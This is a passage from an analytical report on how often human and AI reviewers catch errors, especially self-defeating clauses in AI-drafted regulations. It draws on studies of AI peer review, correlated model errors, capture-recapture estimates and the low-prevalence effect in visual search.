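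Spellbook's survey suggests that real contracts often contain drafting errors, so some of those yes answers may have been right. There is good reason to require an AI critic to name the clauses that could defeat the document and explain how, because a bare yes or no gives a judge nothing to check.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

Researchers have tested newer models mostly on scientific papers. The lowest detection rates come from small or older models whose weights anyone can download. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers and had Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large review them. Together, the two models detected 12.1 percent of the errors. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 papers with one logical error each. Its system, trained from the small model Qwen3-8B, reported 27 percent of the errors. The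 best rival system, which used a version of Qwen3.5 about fifty times larger, reported 21 percent.

ProReviewer keeps notes as it reads, and some of the errors it left out of its review were in those notes. Similarly, the software testers had wrong output on their screens and overlooked it. An agency that uses an AI critic may therefore want to see the critic's notes as well as its final review.

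Stronger models find far more errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, altered ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important sentences. In the broadest comparison, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested 12 reviewing systems on 30 papers in astrophysics and machine learning. One was their own, Skepthical, which combines several models with programs that check calculations and retrieve cited papers.

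| Study | Best AI reviewer | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | ProReviewer, built on Qwen3-8B | 115, one per paper | 27% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | Several per paper, in 24 papers | 71.6% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort | 100, ten per paper | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical | 177, up to four per copy | 70.6% |
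| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 180, four per copy | 81.1% |

The 27 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what AI reviewers can do now. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so even the higher rates may be out of date.

These rates are more than twice those of the *BMJ*'s referees, but none of the studies asked people to find the same planted errors. Models wrote many of the errors, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that AI reviewers may notice these more easily than the ones experts worry about.

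Genuine errors may be much harder to find than planted ones. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested its own system, which uses Claude Sonnet 4, on AI conference papers with 1,164 planted contradictions. The system caught more than 70 percent of those that affected a paper's main claims. In papers withdrawn because of an error, it identified that error in only 16 percent of cases, or 26 percent when similar criticisms counted. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, so the difference in subject may explain part of the gap. Still, the detection rate for planted errors is probably higher than the rate for errors that drafters make naturally.

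### The faults that AI critics miss

AI critics, like people, are weak at spotting omissions. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models quickly found them, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text. Of the 100 errors in the final version, seven were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. One paper was missing its statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, which should make a careful reader wonder whether they had left out inconvenient results. A missing penalty clause in a regulation is a similar omission.

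An adversarial reader might do better because the role gives them a reason to look for missing text. Someone planning to ignore a reporting duty will ask what the penalty is. The experiments with papers did not test this, since the systems were told to review the papers rather than exploit them.

Mismatches between parts of a document are also hard to catch. Zubeldia and colleagues divided their general errors into three grades of severity. The middle grade included mismatches between a paper's methods and its results, perhaps the nearest equivalent of a rule whose definitions do not serve its purpose. Excluding the two weakest systems, AI reviewers found 41 percent of the middle-grade errors in astrophysics and 45 percent in machine learning, compared with 54 and 71 percent of the mildest errors, such as typos. The gap could be partly due to chance, since there were only 15 papers in each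 field.

A second reader may catch more errors by reading one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the document's definitions and claims, as OpenAIReview does with papers. With GPT-5.5, this method detected 71.6 percent of errors, compared with 59.8 percent when the model read the whole paper at once. Detection of false claims rose from 67 to 83 percent, but detection of small changes to equations hardly rose. The same method might help with a regulation in which a definition undermines a duty several pages away.

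### Telling the critic what to look for

Zubeldia and colleagues also varied the instructions. The shortest was a one-sentence request for a referee report. A 471-word version named four kinds of error to look for, with brief examples. The longest was nearly 6,000 words and explained how to search for each kind. The table gives the results for the astrophysics papers. The last column is the share of a model's comments on unaltered papers that were clearly false.

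| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | False comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 36.7% | 60.5% | 11.9% | 1–9% |
| Four kinds of error named | 52.5% | 68.9% | 20.9% | 17–27% |
| Detailed procedure | 53.3% | 61.3% | 37.3% | 3–6% |

For the two stronger models, naming the kinds of error produced most or all of the gain, much as a plain instruction did for programmers in the trial of security checklists. In astrophysics, the longer instructions helped mainly by reducing false alarms, but they did not reduce them in machine learning. When Alharbi used a single sentence to tell the two older models to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures, detection rose from 12.1 to 22.2 percent.

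A model may not check something even when it can. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and search for documents, never retrieved a cited paper during the astrophysics test, although it was allowed to. Skepthical, which was required to retrieve cited papers, caught 46.7 percent of the citation errors, compared with 26.7 percent for Claude Code with the same detailed instructions. The advantage disappeared for machine-learning papers, probably because the models already knew that literature.

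A pipeline operator's safety manual is unlikely to be in any model's training data. If a clause gives the manual precedence over the rule, the critic needs a copy of the manual and an instruction to report which of the manual's provisions replace the rule's.

### Whether the critic shares the drafter's blind spots

The main objection to using AI as the second reader is that it may resemble the AI that wrote the draft. If a model writes a bad definition because it misunderstands how investigations end, the same misunderstanding could lead it to approve the definition.

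Models make similar mistakes when they answer questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found especially high correlations among accurate models and among those from the same developer.

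A common reply is to use a different model as the critic. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent.

The difference may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its independence, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better as a reviewer than the model that wrote the material. The records of the same-model reviews are also incomplete, and Song had to exclude one run of uncertain origin. On this evidence, an agency choosing a reviewer should give more weight to the model's ability than to whether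 it comes from a different developer.

Combining the findings of several models brings clearer gains. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models together caught 83.3 percent of the planted errors, nearly 12 percentage points more than the best one alone. Litvak's systems together caught 93 of 100, while the best one alone caught 71. Running the same model three times with the same instructions added nothing.

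The pooled systems still missed far more than they would have if their misses were independent. Multiplying the six models' miss rates gives an expected combined rate of less than 1 percent, but the actual rate was 16.7 percent. The same calculation for the 11 systems that Litvak lists gives almost no missed errors, but none of the systems found seven of the errors. The nine student teams that inspected the railway document also missed more together than they would have if their misses were independent, so human reviewers' misses can be correlated too.

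How an agency combines the models matters too. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the Colombian questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. Since one valid route is enough to show that a rule can fail, the judge should see every route, including those that only one critic found.

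Another possible reply is that changing the task can change a model's results considerably. With the same model and tools, Claude Code found 28.8 percent of the astrophysics errors when given the one-sentence request and 61 percent when given the detailed instructions. Similarly, a model that has just drafted a rule might find more flaws when told to evade the rule than when asked whether it is sound.

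Neither reply has been fully tested, because researchers inserted the errors in all these experiments. Planted errors can show whether a critic finds faults in a particular model's text, but not whether it finds faults that arose from the model's own misunderstanding. To test that, researchers would need to have experts identify natural faults in AI drafts, then compare how well the drafting model and other critics find them.

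### People and AI together

People and AI reviewers tend to comment on different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared the official human reviews of 70 machine-learning papers with the combined comments of three AI systems. In each paper, about seven paragraphs drew comments from both people and AI, and about 15 drew comments only from AI. People also raised about nine concerns per paper that no AI system did. The AI comments tended to be about technical details and unsupported claims, while people wrote 80 percent of the comments on broad matters such as novelty.

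A lawyer might therefore be better at judging whether a rule would achieve anything, and an AI critic at tracing its definitions. But some cases are hard for both humans and AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes, for example, that breast lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI.

When drafting contracts, AI seems more likely than lawyers to warn of risks. LawNext describes a study in which lawyers and 13 AI tools did 30 contract-drafting tasks. In the high-risk tasks, specialised legal tools warned explicitly of a risk in 83 percent of their drafts and general tools in 55 percent. The lawyers gave no warnings, even about a penalty clause that might have been unenforceable in New York. They were asked to write contracts rather than review them, so some may have noticed a risk without mentioning it.

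Two earlier experiments at OpenAI tested people and AI critics together. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model's critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also described bugs that did not exist. Teams of people and AI caught about as many real bugs as the AI alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. This result supports having a person judge what the critic finds, although the models are now old and neither experiment used legal text.

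### The time that false alarms take

Most of the AI review systems that Zubeldia and colleagues priced cost between $0.34 and $2.41 per paper. The time that people spend checking the comments is a larger burden than this expense.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and found 71 planted errors, about seven comments per error. If a reviewer needed five minutes per comment, checking one paper would take more than four hours. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 errors with 227 comments, which would take a little under two hours per paper to check. Each additional error that GPT-5.5 found would require about 75 more minutes of checking. Some of the other comments may have identified real problems in the original papers, but Litvak did not check them.

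The false-alarm rates from the astrophysics and machine-learning papers look more manageable. Skepthical made about seven comments on each unaltered paper, and only 3 to 4 percent were clearly false. But that figure leaves out debatable comments, and a true comment may still not be worth a lawyer's time. When OpenAIReview's users disliked a comment, it was most often because the comment was wrong (39 percent). In other cases, an author dismissed a valid point (22 percent) or the comment was trivial (17 percent). Users voted on only 2.5 percent of comments, so these figures don't show how common each kind is overall.

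A shorter list saves time but leaves out some faults. Reviewer3, a commercial system that reports only a few high-priority comments, found 30 of Litvak's 100 errors and 26.5 percent of those that Nguyen and colleagues planted.

Written routes may offer a better compromise. A judge can reject a bad route at the first step the text forbids, and a complaint about style can't be written as a route. A valid route takes longer to confirm, perhaps hours in a field as complex as tax. For the pipeline rule it would take a few minutes, because the judge would need to check only the reporting duty, the definition and whether any other clause requires a report.

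## Estimating the chance that a bad clause survives review

An agency about to publish an AI-drafted rule needs to know how likely the rule is to still contain a self-defeating provision. That depends on how often reviewers catch such provisions and on how many drafts contain one to begin with.

Suppose that one draft in ten has a self-defeating provision, that a review catches 35 percent of them, and that reviewers never object to sound text. Of 1,000 drafts, 100 are bad. The review catches 35 of these, so 965 drafts pass, and 65 of those are bad. A draft that has passed review therefore has a 6.7 percent chance (65/965) of containing a self-defeating provision, only about a third lower than the 10 percent chance before review.

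This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The 35 percent is roughly the share that a team of three students found in the railway requirements. The one in ten is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often AI drafts contain these clauses. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If one draft in 50 were bad, the risk after a clean review would be 1.3 percent, and if three in ten were bad, it would be 22 percent.

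Real reviewers sometimes raise false alarms about sound text. The 6.7 percent still holds if false alarms are equally likely in good and bad drafts, because they then stop the same share of each that would otherwise pass. A long draft can also have more than one bad clause. If it has three, and the review has an independent 35 percent chance of catching each, the review will catch all three only about 4 percent of the time.

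### Why nine teams did not find 98 percent

An agency can easily overestimate how much adding reviewers would reduce the risk. The nine railway teams together found 77.8 percent of the faults, but they would have found 98 percent if each team had independently had a 35.1 percent chance of finding each fault.

Kantorowitz and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which some faults are harder to find than others. They ranked the faults in each experiment by how many teams had found them. Any one team had about a 90 percent chance of finding the easiest fault, and the chance fell roughly in a straight line to zero as the faults got harder. No team found the remaining faults, which made up about a fifth of the total for advanced students.

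The share of faults that several teams will find follows from this in four steps:

1. Give each findable fault a position x, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. One team's chance of finding it is p = 0.9 × (1 − x).
2. The chance that N teams all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one team finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.
3. Averaged over all positions from 0 to 1, that chance comes to 1 − (1 − 0.1ᴺ⁺¹) / (0.9 × (N + 1)).
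4. Only four-fifths of the faults are findable, so multiply the average by 0.8.

For one team, step 3 gives an average of 0.45 and step 4 gives 36 percent, close to the 35.1 percent in the railway experiment. For three teams, the same steps give 0.722 and 58 percent. If every fault were equally hard to find, three teams would catch about 73 percent. The table shows where the difference comes from.

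| Fault | One team | Three teams | Nine teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 90% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Halfway down the line | 45% | 83% | 99.5% |
| Near the bottom of the line | 10% | 27% | 61% |
| Beyond the line | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all faults | 36% | 58% | 71% |

Extra teams mostly find the same easy faults again. The teams in this model work independently and miss the same faults only because those faults are hard for everyone. Reviewers who also share training or reading habits could have even more missed faults in common.

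A second team raises the detection rate by 14 percentage points, while a ninth raises it by one. If one draft in ten is bad, the second team would stop about 14 more bad clauses per 1,000 drafts, and the ninth about one more. If three teams review a draft and find nothing, the chance that it contains a bad clause falls from 10 percent to 4.5 percent. If nine teams find nothing, it falls to 3.1 percent. It would fall to 0.2 percent after nine such reviews if the teams were independent and all faults were equally hard to catch.

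The model probably underestimates how many faults a large number of reviewers would catch. It gives 71 percent for nine teams, almost seven points below what the railway teams found. One reason is that Kantorowitz and colleagues treat the faults that no team found as impossible to find. But if each team has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault, seven teams will all miss it almost half the time. A top probability of 80 percent and a ceiling of 88 percent would fit the railway results better, giving 35 percent for one team and 77 percent for nine. About an eighth of the faults would then be impossible to find, instead of a fifth.

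Kantorowitz and colleagues call the ceiling the reviewers' "level of expertise". They put it at 0.6 for first-year students and 0.8 for advanced students, and suggest it might be 0.9 for professionals, though they had not tested any. With a ceiling of 0.9, one team would find about 40 percent of the faults and three would find 65 percent. But the teams of developers at Lucent found only 25 percent when they read without a method.

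An agency also cannot assume that a self-defeating provision is as easy to catch as the average fault. The definition of "confirmed" in the pipeline rule reads well and contradicts nothing, so it is probably one of the harder faults to catch. In the model, one team's average detection rate for the hardest 60 percent of faults is 15 percent. At that rate, a clean review would reduce a 10 percent risk only to 8.6 percent.

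### Planting faults to measure a review

An agency could measure its own detection rate instead of using one from students. Harlan Mills proposed a way to do this at IBM in 1972, for testing programs. Someone plants known faults before the check begins, and the share of these that the checkers find is an estimate of the share they find of the faults that were already there.

Suppose a colleague plants ten faults in a draft regulation, and the reviewers find six of them along with nine of the draft's original faults. The reviewers apparently found 60 percent of the faults, so the draft had about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 original faults, of which about six remain.

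As Kantorowitz and colleagues point out, this method works to the extent that the planted faults are representative of the real ones. According to Briand, El-Emam and colleagues in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), John Musa and colleagues objected in the 1980s that testers find planted faults much more easily than natural ones. If the reviewers in the example had caught only 30 percent of the natural faults, the draft would have started with 30 natural faults, and 21 would remain instead of six. AI reviewers of scientific papers have similarly found planted errors more easily than genuine ones.

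Tests that use planted faults are likely to overstate the catch rate most for self-defeating provisions. A colleague can plant only the kinds of fault they can think of, and a reviewer with similar training may think of the same ones. Faults that nobody in the office would think of are never planted, so reviewers' failure to notice them does not lower the measured rate.

Planting faults also requires careful record-keeping in a legal office, because a planted clause left in the final text would be a real fault. It would be safest to plant faults in a review copy and make all corrections in a separate master copy.

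### Estimating from what two reviewers both found

Capture-recapture estimates the number of faults from the overlap between two reviewers' lists, so it doesn't require planting faults in the document. Suppose one reviewer finds six faults, another finds five, and two faults are on both lists.

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 2 | 4 |
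| First reviewer missed it | 3 | Unknown |

Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 faults in all. The two reviewers have found nine of them, so the unknown number in the table is six.

With numbers this small, one comment can change the estimate a lot. If the reviewers had shared three faults, the estimate would be 10, and if they had shared one, it would be 30. Someone has to decide whether "Definition of 'confirmed' could be clearer" refers to the same fault as a colleague's note that the deadline never starts, and that decision could change the estimate by several faults. A correction for small samples, which El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend for pairs of reviewers, gives 13. It adds one to each of the three numbers before the calculation and subtracts one from the result.

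The reviewers must also look for the same kinds of faults. If one traces deadlines while the other checks exceptions, they will find few of the same faults, and the small overlap will make the formula overestimate how many both missed. An agency that assigns each reviewer a different reading procedure therefore can't use the overlap to estimate how many faults remain.

### How accurate the estimates proved

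Briand and colleagues tested several versions of capture-recapture on inspections in which NASA staff read requirements documents with 15 to 29 known faults. For every possible combination of readers, they compared the estimated number of faults with the true number.

With two readers, the simple formula typically came out 45 percent too low. If the estimate of 15 in the example were wrong by that much, the draft would have had about 27 faults, and 18 would remain instead of six. With three readers, the steadier methods were still 28 to 34 percent too low. Briand and colleagues concluded that the estimates are not accurate enough to use with fewer than four readers. An earlier version of the study, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), reported a typical error of 5 to 16 percent with four or more readers,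 for methods that allow some faults to be harder to find than others. Few agencies are likely to have four people read every draft separately.

Briand and colleagues tried scaling up every estimate by the usual shortfall, using the errors on seven documents to correct the estimate for the eighth. This improved the average but not the individual estimates. Those that had been far too low were still too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high. The figure of 27 therefore illustrates the error but is not a better estimate.

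The estimates run low mainly because some faults are harder to find than others. El-Emam and Laitenberger show the effect in a simulation with 30 faults and two equally good reviewers, each with a 45 percent chance of finding an easy fault and a 5 percent chance of finding a hard one. The corrected formula's estimate was typically only 3 percent too low when all the faults were easy, 57 percent too low when 20 of the 30 were hard, and 85 percent too low when all were hard. In that last case the simple formula usually gave no answer, because the reviewers found no faults in common and the formula then divides by zero.

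In an extreme case, a draft might have ten faults that every reviewer finds and ten that no reviewer can see. The formula gives a total of 10 × 10 ÷ 10 = 10 faults, so two reviewers would conclude that they had found everything. Planting faults has the same weakness if all the planted faults are the kind that every reviewer finds.

Neither method is much use for a single draft that contains one self-defeating provision. If both reviewers miss it, they have no overlap to count for that kind of error, and the typing errors and wrong cross-references they did find may produce a reassuring estimate. An agency would have to pool results from many drafts, counting only self-defeating provisions.

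A simpler method is to ask reviewers how much they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which the typical answer was accurate, but the professionals in the Basili and Selby experiment were overconfident. Even when the typical error is zero, individual estimates can be much too high or too low, so one reviewer's estimate may still be a poor guide.

### Faults that hardly ever appear

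Most of these rates come from documents with many faults, while a long regulation might have only one self-defeating provision, or none. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, although most of the studies used images.

The best-known demonstration is by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, who in 2005 had volunteers search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of trials with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The effect can be even stronger when targets are extremely rare. In an airport-security game, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according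 to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different, so some of the gap could be due to how hard they were to recognise.

Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, took 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not, gave them fictitious names, and added them to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Even then, only about 1 percent of the images showed cancer. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 30 percent of the cancers.

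Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing that it was an experiment. Half of the images now showed cancer, and the radiologists missed only 12 percent of the cancers. The service had missed 15 of these cancers the first time. All six radiologists found seven of the 15, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them, so all 15 had been visible in the images.

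Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, since one was a hospital and the other a laboratory. But people would presumably take more care when they believed the patients were real, which should have reduced the misses in the hospital.

People seem to miss rare targets more because they are reluctant to report them than because they can't see them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one but were no worse at telling targets from other things. A lawyer who has read thirty sound pages may similarly pause at the definition of "confirmed", decide it is probably fine, and read on.

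The effect may be larger in the laboratory than in a legal office. Caruso and colleagues found that it was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, because they were repeatedly reminded how rare the targets were. A lawyer gets no such feedback after each clause. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect even reversed, and people began to count more things as targets when real ones became scarce. The combined results also show signs of publication bias, so small studies with weak effects may have gone unpublished. In some experiments, people also missed targets because they had fallen into a rhythm of pressing the "nothing here" key, a habit with no close parallel in reading a regulation.

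### Planting test cases to keep reviewers alert

Airports have long used software called threat image projection to deal with rare threats. It adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real bags, then shows the screener a message that the threat was a test. This keeps threats from becoming too rare on the screen and gives the airport a detection rate for each screener.

Experiments only partly support the idea that planting targets helps people find more of the real ones. In laboratory tests, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but this also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*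 reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that people searching for a rare letter T among Ls missed fewer Ts when researchers scattered known targets through the task and told people afterwards how they had done. When there were two kinds of rare target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the known targets. If an agency planted only faulty definitions in drafts, its reviewers might get better at catching those but still miss a rule with no penalty.

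Planting flawed provisions is easier to justify as a way to measure detection under realistic conditions. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use their method to audit screening. An agency could do the same by planting one self-defeating provision in the review copy of each of 50 long drafts. If its reviewers caught 15, the detection rate would be 30 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 percent. If they also caught six self-defeating provisions that were already in the drafts, there were probably about 20 to begin with, and reviewers missed about 14. That estimate would be too low if the planted provisions were easier to notice than the original ones.

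### Adjusting a detection rate for rarity

No experiment shows how much less often reviewers catch bad clauses in legal text when those clauses are rare, so the best available option is to apply the change in detection rate from the mammography study. Two reasonable ways of doing this give quite different results.

The simpler way is to scale the detection rate. The radiologists found 88 percent of the cancers when they were common and 70 percent when they were rare, a drop of about a fifth. The same proportional drop would lower a 35 percent detection rate to 28 percent.

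The other method uses odds, which better suit a shift in people's threshold. The radiologists found about seven cancers for each one they missed when cancers were common, and a little over two when cancers were rare, so the odds of detection fell to about a third. A detection rate of 35 percent equals odds of 0.54, and a third of those odds gives a detection rate of about 15 percent.

One experimental result can be compared with the two adjusted figures. Braz and colleagues had programmers review code with only two planted faults, and 21 percent of those who weren't warned about security found the missing limit. That rate falls between the two figures, but it comes from a single flaw, and the reviewers lacked the warning that students in the requirements experiments had.

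Rarity might also help reviewers. Some referees may have stopped looking after finding some of the errors, but a reviewer whose draft contains only one bad clause has no others to find first. Nobody has measured how much this offsets the loss of alertness.

### A range for one careful reader

Most agencies will want an estimate for one person, but the 35 percent from the railway experiment is for a team of three. Individual students who read requirements from an assigned perspective found about 25 percent of the faults. The *BMJ*'s referees found a similar share of the major errors in papers, and the programmers in the Basili and Selby experiment found 50 percent of the faults. A range of 25 to 50 percent is a fair starting point for one reader who encounters faults often. The lawyers who reviewed confidentiality agreements for LawGeex scored higher, but they were looking for familiar topics.

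| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, with faults common | 25% | 50% |
| After adjusting for rarity | 10% | 40% |
| After adjusting for AI polish | 8% | 40% |

To adjust for rarity, the low estimate uses the odds method and the high estimate uses the simpler scaling. To adjust for polish, the low estimate applies a 22 percent fall, the larger of the two that Atlassian measured in its experiment. The high estimate makes no adjustment for polish, because it made no clear difference to experienced managers.

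In round numbers, one careful reader would catch between 10 and 40 percent of self-defeating provisions in AI drafts, and miss between 60 and 90 percent. This is a judgement based on experiments with other kinds of document, and it has no statistical margin of error. It assumes that:

- the draft is long and has only one such provision, which is about as hard to find as the average fault in those experiments;
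- the reader knows the subject and the rule's purpose, and has every document that the rule refers to;
- someone has told the reader to look for clauses that would defeat the rule, but has not provided a procedure for tracing each duty;
- no AI critic or second person reads the draft.

Readers could do better than the top of the range if they have seen the same kind of clause fail before, or worse than the bottom if they don't get the warning. Almost none of the programmers with ordinary instructions, for example, noticed the password in the log file.

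If one AI draft in ten contains a self-defeating provision, then 100 of every 1,000 drafts have one, and this reader would pass 60 to 90 of those. A clean review would therefore reduce the risk that a draft contains such a provision from 10 percent to between 6 and 9 percent.
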